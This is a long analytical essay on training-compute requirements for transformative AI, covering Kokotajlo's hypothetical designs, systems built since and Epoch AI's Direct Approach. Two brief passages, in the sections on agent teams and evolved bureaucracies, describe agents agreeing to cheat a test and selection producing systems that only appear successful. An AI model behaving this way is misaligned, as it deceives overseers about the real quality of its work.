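Engineering time is also easy to overlook. Carlsmith noticed that "2020 techniques" could mean either that researchers make no major discovery or that they also do none of the everyday work of getting systems running, such as collecting data, choosing experiments and learning from small results. The scenario allows five years for that work. He thought there was a 25% chance that 10^29 FLOP would be enough in principle, but lowered this to 20% because the work would be difficult to finish by 2030.

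The designs also need to be reliable. Opponents could sometimes trick AlphaStar into making the same stupid mistake repeatedly. This matters much more in a bureaucracy that passes work from one function to the next than it does in a game. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing catches the errors, a chain of a hundred steps succeeds only 37% of the time. The library for Amp(GPT-7) includes functions that check other functions' work, but how well they catch errors depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the functions they check.

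One of the most specific objections concerned a worm. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a commenter calculated what Neuromorph's method would take for an animal that small. Running 100 brains in each of 100 generations, for one simulated day each, comes to

302 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 86,400 × 10^4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP,

which would have cost about $3 at the time. The commenter asked why, in that case, nobody had produced a convincing worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms are unusually hard to simulate for their size, because a genome can give separate instructions to each of 302 neurons but not to each of 86 billion. He also doubted that anyone had tried quite this kind of search, since researchers generally want to understand the worm and not merely to get something that wriggles.

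The commenter replied that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the search would cost only $300. The real problem, in the commenter's view, was that any such project has many unspecified details, some very difficult, that people discover only by trying. Kokotajlo lowered his confidence in Neuromorph somewhat. The objection applies to every design, but less to OmegaStar and GPT-7, because engineers had already built the smaller systems they are modelled on.

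### Why 10^35 says little about 10^29

Shimi, Collman and Perret mainly objected that Kokotajlo never showed how anyone could get 12 more orders of magnitude of compute soon. They found that the hardware forecasts in Cotra's report relied heavily on technology that didn't work yet, and pointed out that bandwidth grows more slowly than computing speed. They suggested that if the most convincing designs all need an unobtainable amount of compute, some readers might reasonably expect transformative AI later than they did before.

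Kokotajlo replied that the designs concern only how much training compute transformative AI requires. They can still make a forecast earlier. Someone who becomes more confident that 10^35 FLOP is enough must put more probability on requirements below 10^35, and some of it may fall on amounts that developers will soon be able to afford.

One reviewer accepted this but asked why any of the probability should fall on much smaller amounts. The reviewer argued that if somebody shows how to make something with 10^12 dollars, we learn nothing about whether 10^6 dollars would be enough. Kokotajlo replied with an analogy. Suppose you hear that a town is building a bridge, and you think it could take anything from 10^2 to 10^9 tons of steel. If you then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, you would rule out the larger amounts and raise the probability of all the smaller ones,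 including the very small ones.

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. A forecaster gives 15% to a requirement of 10^29 FLOP or less, 35% to one between 10^29 and 10^35 FLOP, and 50% to anything higher. After studying the designs, the forecaster gives a 90% probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough. If the forecaster divides the added probability between the two lower ranges in proportion, as with the bridge, they rise to 27% and 63%. But the original 15% may have been the chance of some surprising discovery, which the designs make no more or less likely. In that case, the lowest range stays at 15% and the middle range rises to 75%. The forecasts for the next few years differ by nearly a factor of two, although the forecaster has accepted the same bound in both cases.

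Another commenter illustrated the problem with two coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 if the second lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Seeing that the second coin landed heads rules out a score of 3, but the probability of a score of 1 stays at 50%, because it depends only on the first coin. Scaling up the two remaining probabilities in proportion would wrongly raise it to 67%.

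Kokotajlo accepted the logic but doubted that it applied here. He saw "current methods scale" as covering everything from one extra order of magnitude of compute upwards, so evidence for it should raise the probability of the low end too. The commenter thought the right answer was somewhere between no change and a proportional one, but didn't know where.

Kokotajlo also used his objection to sudden drops in probability to argue for more probability at the low end. Someone who gives an 80% chance that twelve extra OOMs would be enough, but only 20% that six would, has 60 points between seven and twelve. That averages ten per OOM, so the probability has to drop suddenly after twelve. He thought that 80% at twelve should go with at least 50% at nine and perhaps 25% at six. One reviewer defended the drop, arguing that if a trillion times more compute isn't enough, something is fundamentally wrong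 and another factor of ten won't fix it. That could explain a sharp drop somewhere, but not why it should come at the number Kokotajlo happened to pick. Kokotajlo's argument has much less force against Carlsmith, who gives 65% at twelve and 25% at six and so has plenty of probability left to spread above twelve.

A direct case for 10^29 FLOP would need designs that use that much compute. Shrinking Kokotajlo's five designs by a factor of a million gives roughly the following.

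| Design | With about 10^35 FLOP | With about 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | 10^15 parameters, 30,000 games | 10^12 parameters, 100 games |
| Amp(GPT-7) | 10^17 parameters and data points, then 50,000 bureaucracies for 50,000 generations | 10^14 parameters and data points, then 1,600 bureaucracies for 1,600 generations |
| Crystal Nights, starting from apes | A million animals for a million generations | A thousand animals for a thousand generations |
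| Skunkworks | A million times more compute per simulation, a million variants | A thousand times more compute per simulation, a thousand variants |
| Neuromorph | 100,000 brains for 100,000 generations | 100 brains for 100 generations |

Kokotajlo's view that six orders of magnitude would have done almost as well looks doubtful for Crystal Nights and Neuromorph. A thousand generations is very few compared with the 300,000 since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. GPT-7 is the least weakened, since its smaller version still has about 570 times as many parameters as GPT-3. A case for 10^29 FLOP would therefore depend almost entirely on large neural networks, without the other designs that might have worked if those failed.

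Arguing that 10^29 FLOP is enough would also require assuming a very short horizon. With the constants used earlier, Cotra's formula gives 2.7 × 10^14 data points for a network of 10^14 parameters, nearly three times as many as this version of GPT-7 gets even if every token counts as one. At 10^35 FLOP, a designer who has underestimated something by a factor of a hundred can often save that much elsewhere. At 10^29 there is much less to save, so anyone making the argument has to explain which tasks the model would do and why learning to predict text would teach it to do them. A budget of this size is no longer distant, since even threefold yearly progress in algorithms makes a 2026 run of 10^26 FLOP equivalent to nearly 10^29 in 2020 terms.

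### Where each method puts its judgements

Most of Cotra's judgements are numbers in a spreadsheet that anyone can change, and Kokotajlo found where he disagreed with her by changing them. He thought she was too pessimistic about chip prices, but even assuming that Moore's law would continue at its old pace brought her median forward only to about 2045. Changing the compute requirement made a much bigger difference. The spreadsheet also carries uncertainty about shared inputs, such as the brain's speed, through the calculation. Carlsmith worried that his own quick numbers for the designs did not. But the spreadsheet contains very little about what the trained model would do day to day, and the judgement that a brain-sized network would be transformative is only implicit in the spreadsheet's weights.

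Kokotajlo's designs show what the engineers would build, so a reader can object to a particular part, as the commenter did with the worm. A single estimate of 80% or 90% combines most of the other judgements, including how likely the designs are to fail together, whether a brain-sized network is big enough, and whether skill at games would turn into useful work.

Carlsmith suspected that part of the number's appeal was that a trillion sounds like a lot, and wondered what answer the method would have given in earlier decades. Kokotajlo answered that AI experts shown Amp(GPT-7) in 2010 would probably have doubted that it could write grammatical English, because nobody had yet measured how language models improve with size. If so, the method avoids the fault Schneider-Joseph found in Cotra's efficiency factors, which was that they would have given the same confident answer in any year. But then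 the confidence comes mainly from the measured trends, and the designs add much less than their detail suggests.

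## What has been built since along the lines of the designs

Nobody has trained a system with even a millionth of 10^35 FLOP. Engineers have built small systems similar to each of the five designs, though, and some can do far more than their size would have suggested in 2021. Their small size matters when using them as evidence about the designs.

### The compute behind current models

By Kaplan's figure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a billionth of Kokotajlo's compute budget. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says this figure includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a list of one observer's best guesses from April, estimates that training Mythos took about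 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate assumes a third of an Amazon data centre ran for three months at 30% efficiency. The whole data centre could perform 1.7 × 10^27 low-precision operations a month.

Kaplan's warning that outside estimates tend to be too high applies to this one as well. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and now thinks a quarter of that is more likely. For earlier models, Epoch AI gives these estimates:

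| Model | Training FLOP | Epoch AI's confidence | How many times larger 10^35 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision | 4.8 billion |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | 1.6 billion |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 670 million |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | 220 million |

When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known and uses the curve to estimate compute from a model's score. In tests on known models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimates compute for developers with unusually good algorithms, because their models need less compute to reach a given score. This may be part of why outsiders overestimated Claude's training compute. Anthropic believes that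 it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, though Anthropic can't see their data. If so, other companies' models of similar ability probably took more than 10^26 FLOPs.

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is the one for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would take another twelve years to reach 10^35 FLOP, and spending could not keep up for that long.

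More compute has not reliably produced better models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to a shift towards post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

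These figures cover only the final training run, but the Compute Fairy also speeds up experiments, so the fair comparison is with all the compute a laboratory uses. Even if a laboratory's experiments used a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4's training, the total would still be more than five orders of magnitude short. Better algorithms since 2020 make up part of the difference, but far from all of it.

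### Language models with tools and colleagues

Of the five designs, Amp(GPT-7) is the one that companies have come closest to building. Most of its parts now exist in some form.

| Part of the 2021 sketch | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|
| One transformer for text, audio and video, with 10^17 parameters | Multimodal models, far smaller |
| A public library of functions, including web search and clicking on pages | Search, code execution and browser control, plus connectors that outside developers publish |
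| Fine-tuning on the library, so that the model chooses functions and writes new ones | Reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools; models write their own scripts |
| Bureaucracies that split up a task and combine the results | A lead agent that gives parts of a job to sub-agents |
| A continual agent that leaves notes for itself and has a text file stating its goals | Coding agents that save notes and read a file of standing instructions |
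| Retraining on what the agent has learned | Much less common than keeping notes |
| Selection among 50,000 bureaucracies over 50,000 generations | Small experiments with tens of rounds |

The most obvious difference is size. Nesov's revised guess is that an Opus 4 model uses about 450 billion parameters per token, which would make GPT-7 about 220,000 times larger. The sketch also had no equivalent of today's large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Kokotajlo expected the model to learn from examples of functions in use, and he expected evolution to do the rest.

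Organising agents into a bureaucracy does seem to help. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one built at Anthropic, in which a lead agent planned a search and sub-agents carried out the parts. It beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own research test, but used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain from a bureaucracy may therefore come from using more compute on the question, and Kokotajlo's sketch doesn't distinguish this from the effect of good organisation.

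Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set sixteen copies of Claude to work on a C compiler, the program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, and for about $20,000, they wrote 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, with GCC's optimisations turned off. The agents processed about 2.1 billion tokens, which at 450 billion parameters comes to

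2 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 2.1 × 10^9 ≈ 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

A single bureaucracy in the sketch would make 10^8 calls. Even at one token per call, these would use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is ten thousand times as much.

A compiler suits agents because tests immediately show whether it works. On tasks that are easy to check, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI systems can often finish work that would take the best human experts many months, and sometimes years. They make large errors, notice that something isn't working and try again. They do best on projects that are very large but fairly straightforward, and fail more often when a project needs a new idea or a complex method that can't be built up piece by piece.

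Mathematics has the same advantage, because software can check a formal proof line by line. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026 AI had solved open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI's role in mathematics publications is growing. A text predictor can therefore do original intellectual work, which a reader in 2021 might have doubted.

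Performance on ordinary work is less impressive. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that in April the best internal model at an AI company did better than a typical engineer about half the time on tasks that take the engineer five hours, if the tasks are picked at random within the company and weighted by their value. Newer models are better. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Yet when Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee. One research organisation's tasks are a small sample, but they include loosely specified work that benchmarks mostly leave out.

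Large teams of agents also have some of the same problems as human teams. *My picture of the present in AI* describes agents that give sub-agents instructions that are too specific, or assume that the sub-agents know things nobody told them. A whole team can become convinced that a task is impossible when it isn't, and sometimes all the agents agree that a way of cheating the test is acceptable. Adding a person who knows little about the project can help a lot.

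Kokotajlo planned to spend nearly half his budget on finding better ways to organise the calls, and organisation is now one of the main weaknesses. According to the post, this is because training doesn't yet target these large teams. The closest published attempt at Kokotajlo's search is probably the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own program while the underlying language model stays fixed. The system archives successful variants and builds later ones from them. After 80 rounds, it solved 50% of the real software problems on one benchmark, up from 20%. That is a large improvement for a tiny fraction of the search in Kokotajlo's sketch, which calls for 2.5 billion trial runs.

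But *Darwin Gödel Machine* scored each variant on a benchmark. Kokotajlo's bureaucracies each run for three subjective years, and he doesn't say how to judge which did the best work. Where results are hard to judge, selection would have the same problem as reinforcement learning does now, and 50,000 generations of it might produce bureaucracies that are very good at appearing successful, whether or not they do good work.

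### Game players

OmegaStar was to learn 30,000 games, in the hope that it would pick up skills that work across them. Google DeepMind tested this on a small scale with SIMA, an agent that follows everyday-language instructions in three-dimensional games using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reports that a SIMA agent trained on several games outperformed agents trained on just one. On average, an agent did nearly as well in a game it had never seen as an agent trained only on that game. This is encouraging for transfer, although the tasks were actions such as turning left or opening a menu, and most took about ten seconds.

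SIMA 2, from November 2025, is built around Google's Gemini language model. It roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came fairly close to human players in the games it had trained on. It also did better than its predecessor in two games it had never seen. Google DeepMind tested it in worlds newly generated by another model, Genie 3, and it could find its way around them. It still struggled with long tasks and remembered only its recent actions.

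Nvidia's *NitroGen* (2025) comes closer to OmegaStar's range of games. It learned by imitation from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, an average of less than 40 hours per game. OmegaStar would spend as long on each game as AlphaStar spent on StarCraft, which was far longer than any human career. When NitroGen's developers adapted it to unfamiliar games, it completed up to 52% more tasks than a model trained from scratch.

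The OmegaStar design depends on skill at games transferring to useful work, which none of these systems demonstrates. *Play to Generalize* (2025) offers a little direct evidence of such transfer. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play simple games such as Snake, and the model's scores on several mathematics benchmarks rose, although the training included no mathematics. But the model already knew mathematics from its earlier training, so the games may have taught it to use that knowledge more carefully.

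Results since 2021 mostly show transfer from text to games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, finished *Pokémon Blue* in 2025 with some added tools, though it took hundreds of hours. Developers now start with a language model and add games, the reverse of the order in Kokotajlo's design. That design remains largely untested, and there is little sign that anyone has put much compute into training on games first. Epoch AI searched for game-playing systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none, while OmegaStar's games alone would take 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

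### Search guided by a language model

Skunkworks generates designs, simulates them and alters the best. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. Gemini models propose changes, the scoring program tests each result, and the system keeps a varied set of good programs to build on.

*AlphaEvolve* (Alexander Novikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system of the same name found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. The researchers also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity and a faster routine that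 cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These savings are valuable to a company of Google's size, but they are not change on the scale of an industrial revolution.

Skunkworks allowed for 1,000 rounds of 1,000 variants each, or a million designs in all. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals, while FunSearch, an earlier Google system, needed millions. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) needed only about 150 to set a record for packing 26 circles into a square. Changes proposed by a language model are more likely to work than random ones, so the search needs fewer trials. Kokotajlo had expected something similar of a search run by OmegaStar.

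Google hasn't published a total compute figure for AlphaEvolve, but its researchers consider it reasonable to spend around 100 hours of computing on testing one candidate. If each test ran on one H100 at full speed, a thousand candidates would take about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The Skunkworks design allows nearly 300 billion times as much compute as those thousand tests.

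That extra compute would go mainly into larger searches and finer simulations, and AlphaEvolve's successes don't show how much either would help. Its best results are in areas where candidates can be scored exactly, such as matrix multiplication, where a method either gives the right product or doesn't. An engineer simulating a new engine or a protein has to worry that a search will exploit errors in the simulation, and a more intelligent search would probably find such errors faster. This work has produced good results, but so far they mostly support Skunkworks' clever search, which needs less compute, and not its million-fold increase in simulation.

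### Artificial evolution

Work related to Crystal Nights has not come close to producing anything like an animal. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a computer's memory with about 130,000 short random programs and let pairs of them run together and overwrite each other. Programs that copied themselves often appeared and took over, although nothing in the set-up rewarded copying. This gives modest support to the idea that life-like behaviour can arise without a designer. But self-replication was the very beginning of evolution on Earth, and Crystal Nights starts with creatures that already have bodies and minds.

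*Digital Red Queen* (2026), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, studied the arms races that such a world would contain. It used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, an old game in which two programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Each new program had to beat all the earlier ones. Over many rounds the programs got better at beating human-written opponents they had never faced, but separate runs converged on similar behaviour. This convergence is a worry for Crystal Nights, because its programmers rely on a wide variety of minds to find something they can't specify in advance.

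Genie 3 may help reduce the compute needed to simulate a world, since a learned model can generate a plausible scene without calculating all its physics. But in 2025 its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and simulating a species would require a world that lasts for generations.

Developers have little reason to fund a search for whatever language models might lack as long as larger and better-trained models keep improving. The slow progress on this search is therefore better evidence of their priorities than of whether it would work. Nobody has run a search large enough to learn much from its failure.

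### Simulated brains

Neuromorph's critics asked in 2021 why nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Computational Science*, Mengdi Zhao and colleagues described a better one than had existed then. They connected detailed models of 136 of the nematode's 302 neurons to a simulated body in fluid, and the worm zigzagged towards food as real ones do. The simulation reproduces one kind of behaviour, and the researchers adjusted the network to match recordings from real worms.

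In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of the roughly 139,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain and their connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. By stimulating the simulated neurons that taste sugar and seeing which others became active, they correctly predicted several that control feeding. The model does not learn and leaves out most of the chemistry that adjusts a living brain, so the wiring alone evidently carries a lot of information.

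The fly is also a good test of Neuromorph because simulating its brain takes so little compute. At Kokotajlo's 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron, the brain takes 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Running 100 variants for 100 generations, for one simulated day each, would take about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 40 hours on an H100. The full 100,000 variants and 100,000 generations would take 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as a frontier language model. Anyone trying this would start from a nearly complete wiring diagram, whereas Kokotajlo's engineers had to fill large gaps at random. Researchers could now test whether selection can turn a rough copy of a brain into a working one. Until somebody does, it is hard to share Kokotajlo's confidence of more than 50% in a human version.

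For a human brain, the cost depends heavily on how much detail the simulation includes. Researchers at Fudan University have already simulated a network with 86 billion very simple neurons, on some 14,000 graphics processors and far more slowly than real time. At the detailed end, a Japanese and American team ran a model of the mouse cortex in 2025, with 9 million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. A second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to simulate. Fugaku's peak speed is about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so each neuron used at most

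32 × 4 × 10^17 ÷ (9 × 10^6) ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per simulated second.

That is a million times Kokotajlo's figure and would put a human brain at up to 10^23 FLOP/s. The true number is probably much lower, since simulations of this kind seldom come near a machine's peak speed. At 10^23 FLOP/s, 10^35 FLOP would be enough for about 30,000 brain-years instead of the 10 billion in the sketch.

Scanning looks like a bigger obstacle than compute, and more compute alone won't provide a scan. A 2023 report for Wellcome, a research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost between $7 billion and $22 billion. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons, so at the same price per neuron the map would cost trillions of dollars, though prices are falling.

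### One line far ahead of the others

Work along the lines of Amp(GPT-7) has gone furthest by a wide margin, and Kokotajlo deserves credit for describing so much of it in 2021, including the tools, the sub-agents and even the text file of goals. He had GPT-3 and some early demonstrations to work from, but many people saw the same demonstrations and did not expect a text predictor to become an agent that could work on software for days.

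The other lines provide less independent support than their number suggests. SIMA 2 and AlphaEvolve are both built around a Gemini model, and *Digital Red Queen* uses a language model to write its organisms, so several lines advanced together when language models improved. Carlsmith's estimate allowed for this kind of overlap. If language models stop improving before they reach TAI, SIMA 2 and AlphaEvolve will probably stop improving too. That would leave simulated brains and the older, blind kind of evolution, which have produced the least so far.

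The record is harder to interpret as a guide to compute. Systems with most of Amp(GPT-7)'s parts used roughly a billionth of its compute budget, partly because of algorithms that nobody had in 2020. This doesn't necessarily show that Kokotajlo's budget was far too large, because he set it for a system that would transform the world, and nothing built so far fits any of Karnofsky's three descriptions of TAI. AI still can't do all of a scientist's work or most people's jobs unaided, and it hasn't yet changed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

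The evidence should still raise anyone's probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Carlsmith's 35% for something like GPT-7 looks low now, especially since his target was a capable system that plans and understands its situation, and today's agents already do both to some degree. Anyone who stays near 35% has to explain why improvement would stop somewhere in the many orders of magnitude between present systems and GPT-7.

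The best candidate for such an explanation is work that is hard to check. If agents are weak at this work mainly because developers haven't found good ways to train them on it, a larger model and a longer search for better bureaucracies could well overcome that weakness. But if, as Cotra argued, the work requires learning an unfamiliar field from a few months of experience, agents could keep improving at code and proofs for years without becoming transformative.

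## Estimates from scaling laws and prediction loss

It is hard to predict which jobs a larger language model will be able to do, but scaling laws show how much better it should predict text with more compute. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) base their estimate on a scaling law instead of a brain analogy. They estimate how good a model's predictions would have to be for its output to pass as an expert's over the whole length of a task, and then how much compute that would take. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls this the Direct Approach.

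The Direct Approach grew out of dissatisfaction with Cotra's report, which had so many adjustable inputs that its answer covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra's report also forecast only human-level AI, with no easier milestones to check along the way. The Direct Approach has few inputs and applies in principle to anything a model can do by producing a sequence, including moves in a game. A forecaster could try it on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, and compare the estimates with the compute that programs actually needed.

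### Telling a model from a person

A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts real text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 90% gives 0.11, and a probability of 10% gives 2.3. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over many tokens.

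Even a perfect model of human writing would have some loss, because the writer might have liked music instead. Loss therefore has two parts:

loss = H + D

H is the unpredictability of human text, which no model can remove. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss that comes from the model's probabilities differing from the true ones. If people write x with probability p(x) and the model assigns it q(x), then

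D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x)).

Suppose people choose between two words equally often at some point in a sentence, while the model picks one 60% of the time and the other 40%. D is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02.

The same number tells us how quickly a judge could tell the model from a person. An ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and starts with even odds. Each token shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the truth by D on average. To be 90% confident, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, a shift of ln 9, or 2.2. But a judge who stops at 90% confidence is wrong a tenth of the time, so the average shift is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76. The number of tokens needed is

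k = 1.76 / D.

In the example, the judge would need nearly 90 such words.

Human judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person needs s times as many tokens as the ideal judge, where s is a constant they call the slowdown:

k = 1.76 × s / D

A person who notices only 2% of the evidence, for example, has a slowdown of 50.

The last step is to infer that a model that can pass as a person can also do that person's job. Suppose a grandmaster would need 250 moves to tell a program from a human grandmaster. Nearly all chess games are shorter than that, so in any one game the program probably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster. Barnett and Besiroglu generalize this by assuming that if an expert can't tell a model from a competent person over a whole task, the model must be competent at that task. Alan Turing's imitation game relies on the same idea.

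### How much compute a scientific paper takes

To connect D with compute, they use the Chinchilla scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D_t^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D_t the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so the other two terms together are an estimate of D. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (Epoch AI's description of its interactive version prints A as 306, which would cut the answers below by a little more than half.)

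A developer with C FLOP to spend can choose any N and D_t for which 6 × N × D_t = C. At the best choice, the constants give

D ≈ 814 × (C/6)^(−0.154).

Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and its D, the gap between its loss per token and the estimated minimum, is about 0.25. An ideal judge would need seven tokens to tell its text from human writing. A person who needs 53 times as many tokens, the median slowdown in Epoch AI's poll of its own staff, would need about 380, or one long paragraph.

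A scientific paper is a natural next test, since a model that could do a scientist's work would very probably be transformative. Epoch AI uses the average length of a paper in 2014, which was 8.4 pages.

- Length: 8.4 pages of 500 words, or 4,200 words, which is about 5,600 tokens
- Slowdown: 53
- Largest D that would pass: 1.76 × 53 / 5,600 = 0.0167
- C/6: (814 / 0.0167)^(1/0.1535) ≈ 3.4 × 10^30
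- Training compute: 2 × 10^31 FLOP

The exponent in the fourth line is about 6.5, so the compute estimate is very sensitive to the length of the text. A text twice as long takes 91 times as much compute, and a text ten times as long takes about three million times as much.

In 2024 Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues rebuilt the data from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and found that the published constants of the scaling law didn't fit it well. Their fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the estimate for the same paper falls to 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, about 120 times less. The two curves are fairly close for models of Chinchilla's size, and most of the gap comes from extrapolating beyond that size.

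### The distribution and the upper bound

Nobody knows the right length or slowdown, so Barnett and Besiroglu asked colleagues at Epoch AI and averaged their answers. This gave a 70% range of about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length, with a median near 21,000, or almost the length of four papers. The 70% range for the slowdown was 10 to 289. Combined with the original constants, these estimates give a median requirement of about 10^35 FLOP, with a 70% range from 10^28 to 10^42.

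That is very close to Cotra's median, although hers is for the algorithms of 2020. The middle 90% of the distribution covers about 23 OOMs, so basing the estimate on a scaling law instead of the brain has not made it any more certain. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to narrow their range, in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop once they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing their speed with an ideal judge's would give the slowdown.

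About 7% of the probability falls below 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time, which had not produced transformative AI. The adjusted estimate therefore treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely with larger training runs. This also lowers the probability near 10^25 FLOP, which avoids the sudden jump that removing only the probability below that point would create.

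Epoch AI describes the result as a soft upper bound, because a model that can pass as an expert can do the expert's work, but a model might also do the work without being able to pass as one. A program can play Go extremely well in a style that is clearly not human, and developers may well find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people. Epoch AI doubts that the bound is more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models of this kind remain the dominant approach. For a central estimate, it multiplies the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP by 5/7, so a requirement of 10^39 FLOP becomes 10^35, and one of 10^35 becomes about 10^32.

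Barnett's own central figure is also about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, that would be about 3 × 10^33 FLOP in Cotra's terms, between her short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors. Barnett's range is far narrower than the formula's, so much of his confidence must come from something other than the formula. The corrected constants lower the median of the upper bound from 10^35 to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, and applying the factor of 5/7 then gives about 2 × 10^30.

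### A judge who is strict and slow

Epoch AI calls the slowdown perhaps its most subjective input. The slowdown also affects the estimate more than any other input. With an ideal judge, training a model to write one scientific paper would take more than 10^42 FLOP, which is above Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. Assuming instead a human reader who misses 98% of the evidence lowers the estimate by 11 orders of magnitude.

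This causes a problem for the claim that passing implies competence. A careless judge can't tell a real experiment from a plausible invention, so a model could pass without being able to do the research. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to be as strong as necessary, with tools and unlimited time. Passing a judge who used them to rerun the experiments would be much better evidence of competence, but such a judge is unlikely to have a slowdown as high as 53. If the figure were 5.3, the requirement would rise from 2 × 10^31 to nearly 10^38 FLOP. It isn't clear that a judge can be careful enough for passing to show competence and still have a slowdown high enough to keep the compute requirement reasonable.

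A smaller difficulty is that loss measures how well the model predicts human text, while the judge reads text the model wrote. This hardly matters when the model's probabilities are very close to those of human text. But the judge could still identify a model with low loss if, once every few thousand tokens, it writes something no person would.

### Human text as the target

Loss counts every token equally, whether the model is predicting an equation or guessing that the writer would say "large" instead of "big". Some of the last improvements in loss probably come from predicting obscure names, habits of style and other things that a scientist doesn't need. To that extent, the Direct Approach requires a lower loss than necessary.

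Models can already solve hard problems even when their writing is distinguishable from a person's. A 2026 training run of 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to between 3 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023 terms, depending on whether algorithms improved threefold or sixfold a year. By the original formula, an expert would need only 1,400 to 2,000 tokens, less than half a scientific paper, to recognise such a model's output. Yet models of this generation have solved open problems in mathematics. The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant makes it far more useful, but also tends to give it a recognisable style that makes it easier to tell from a person.

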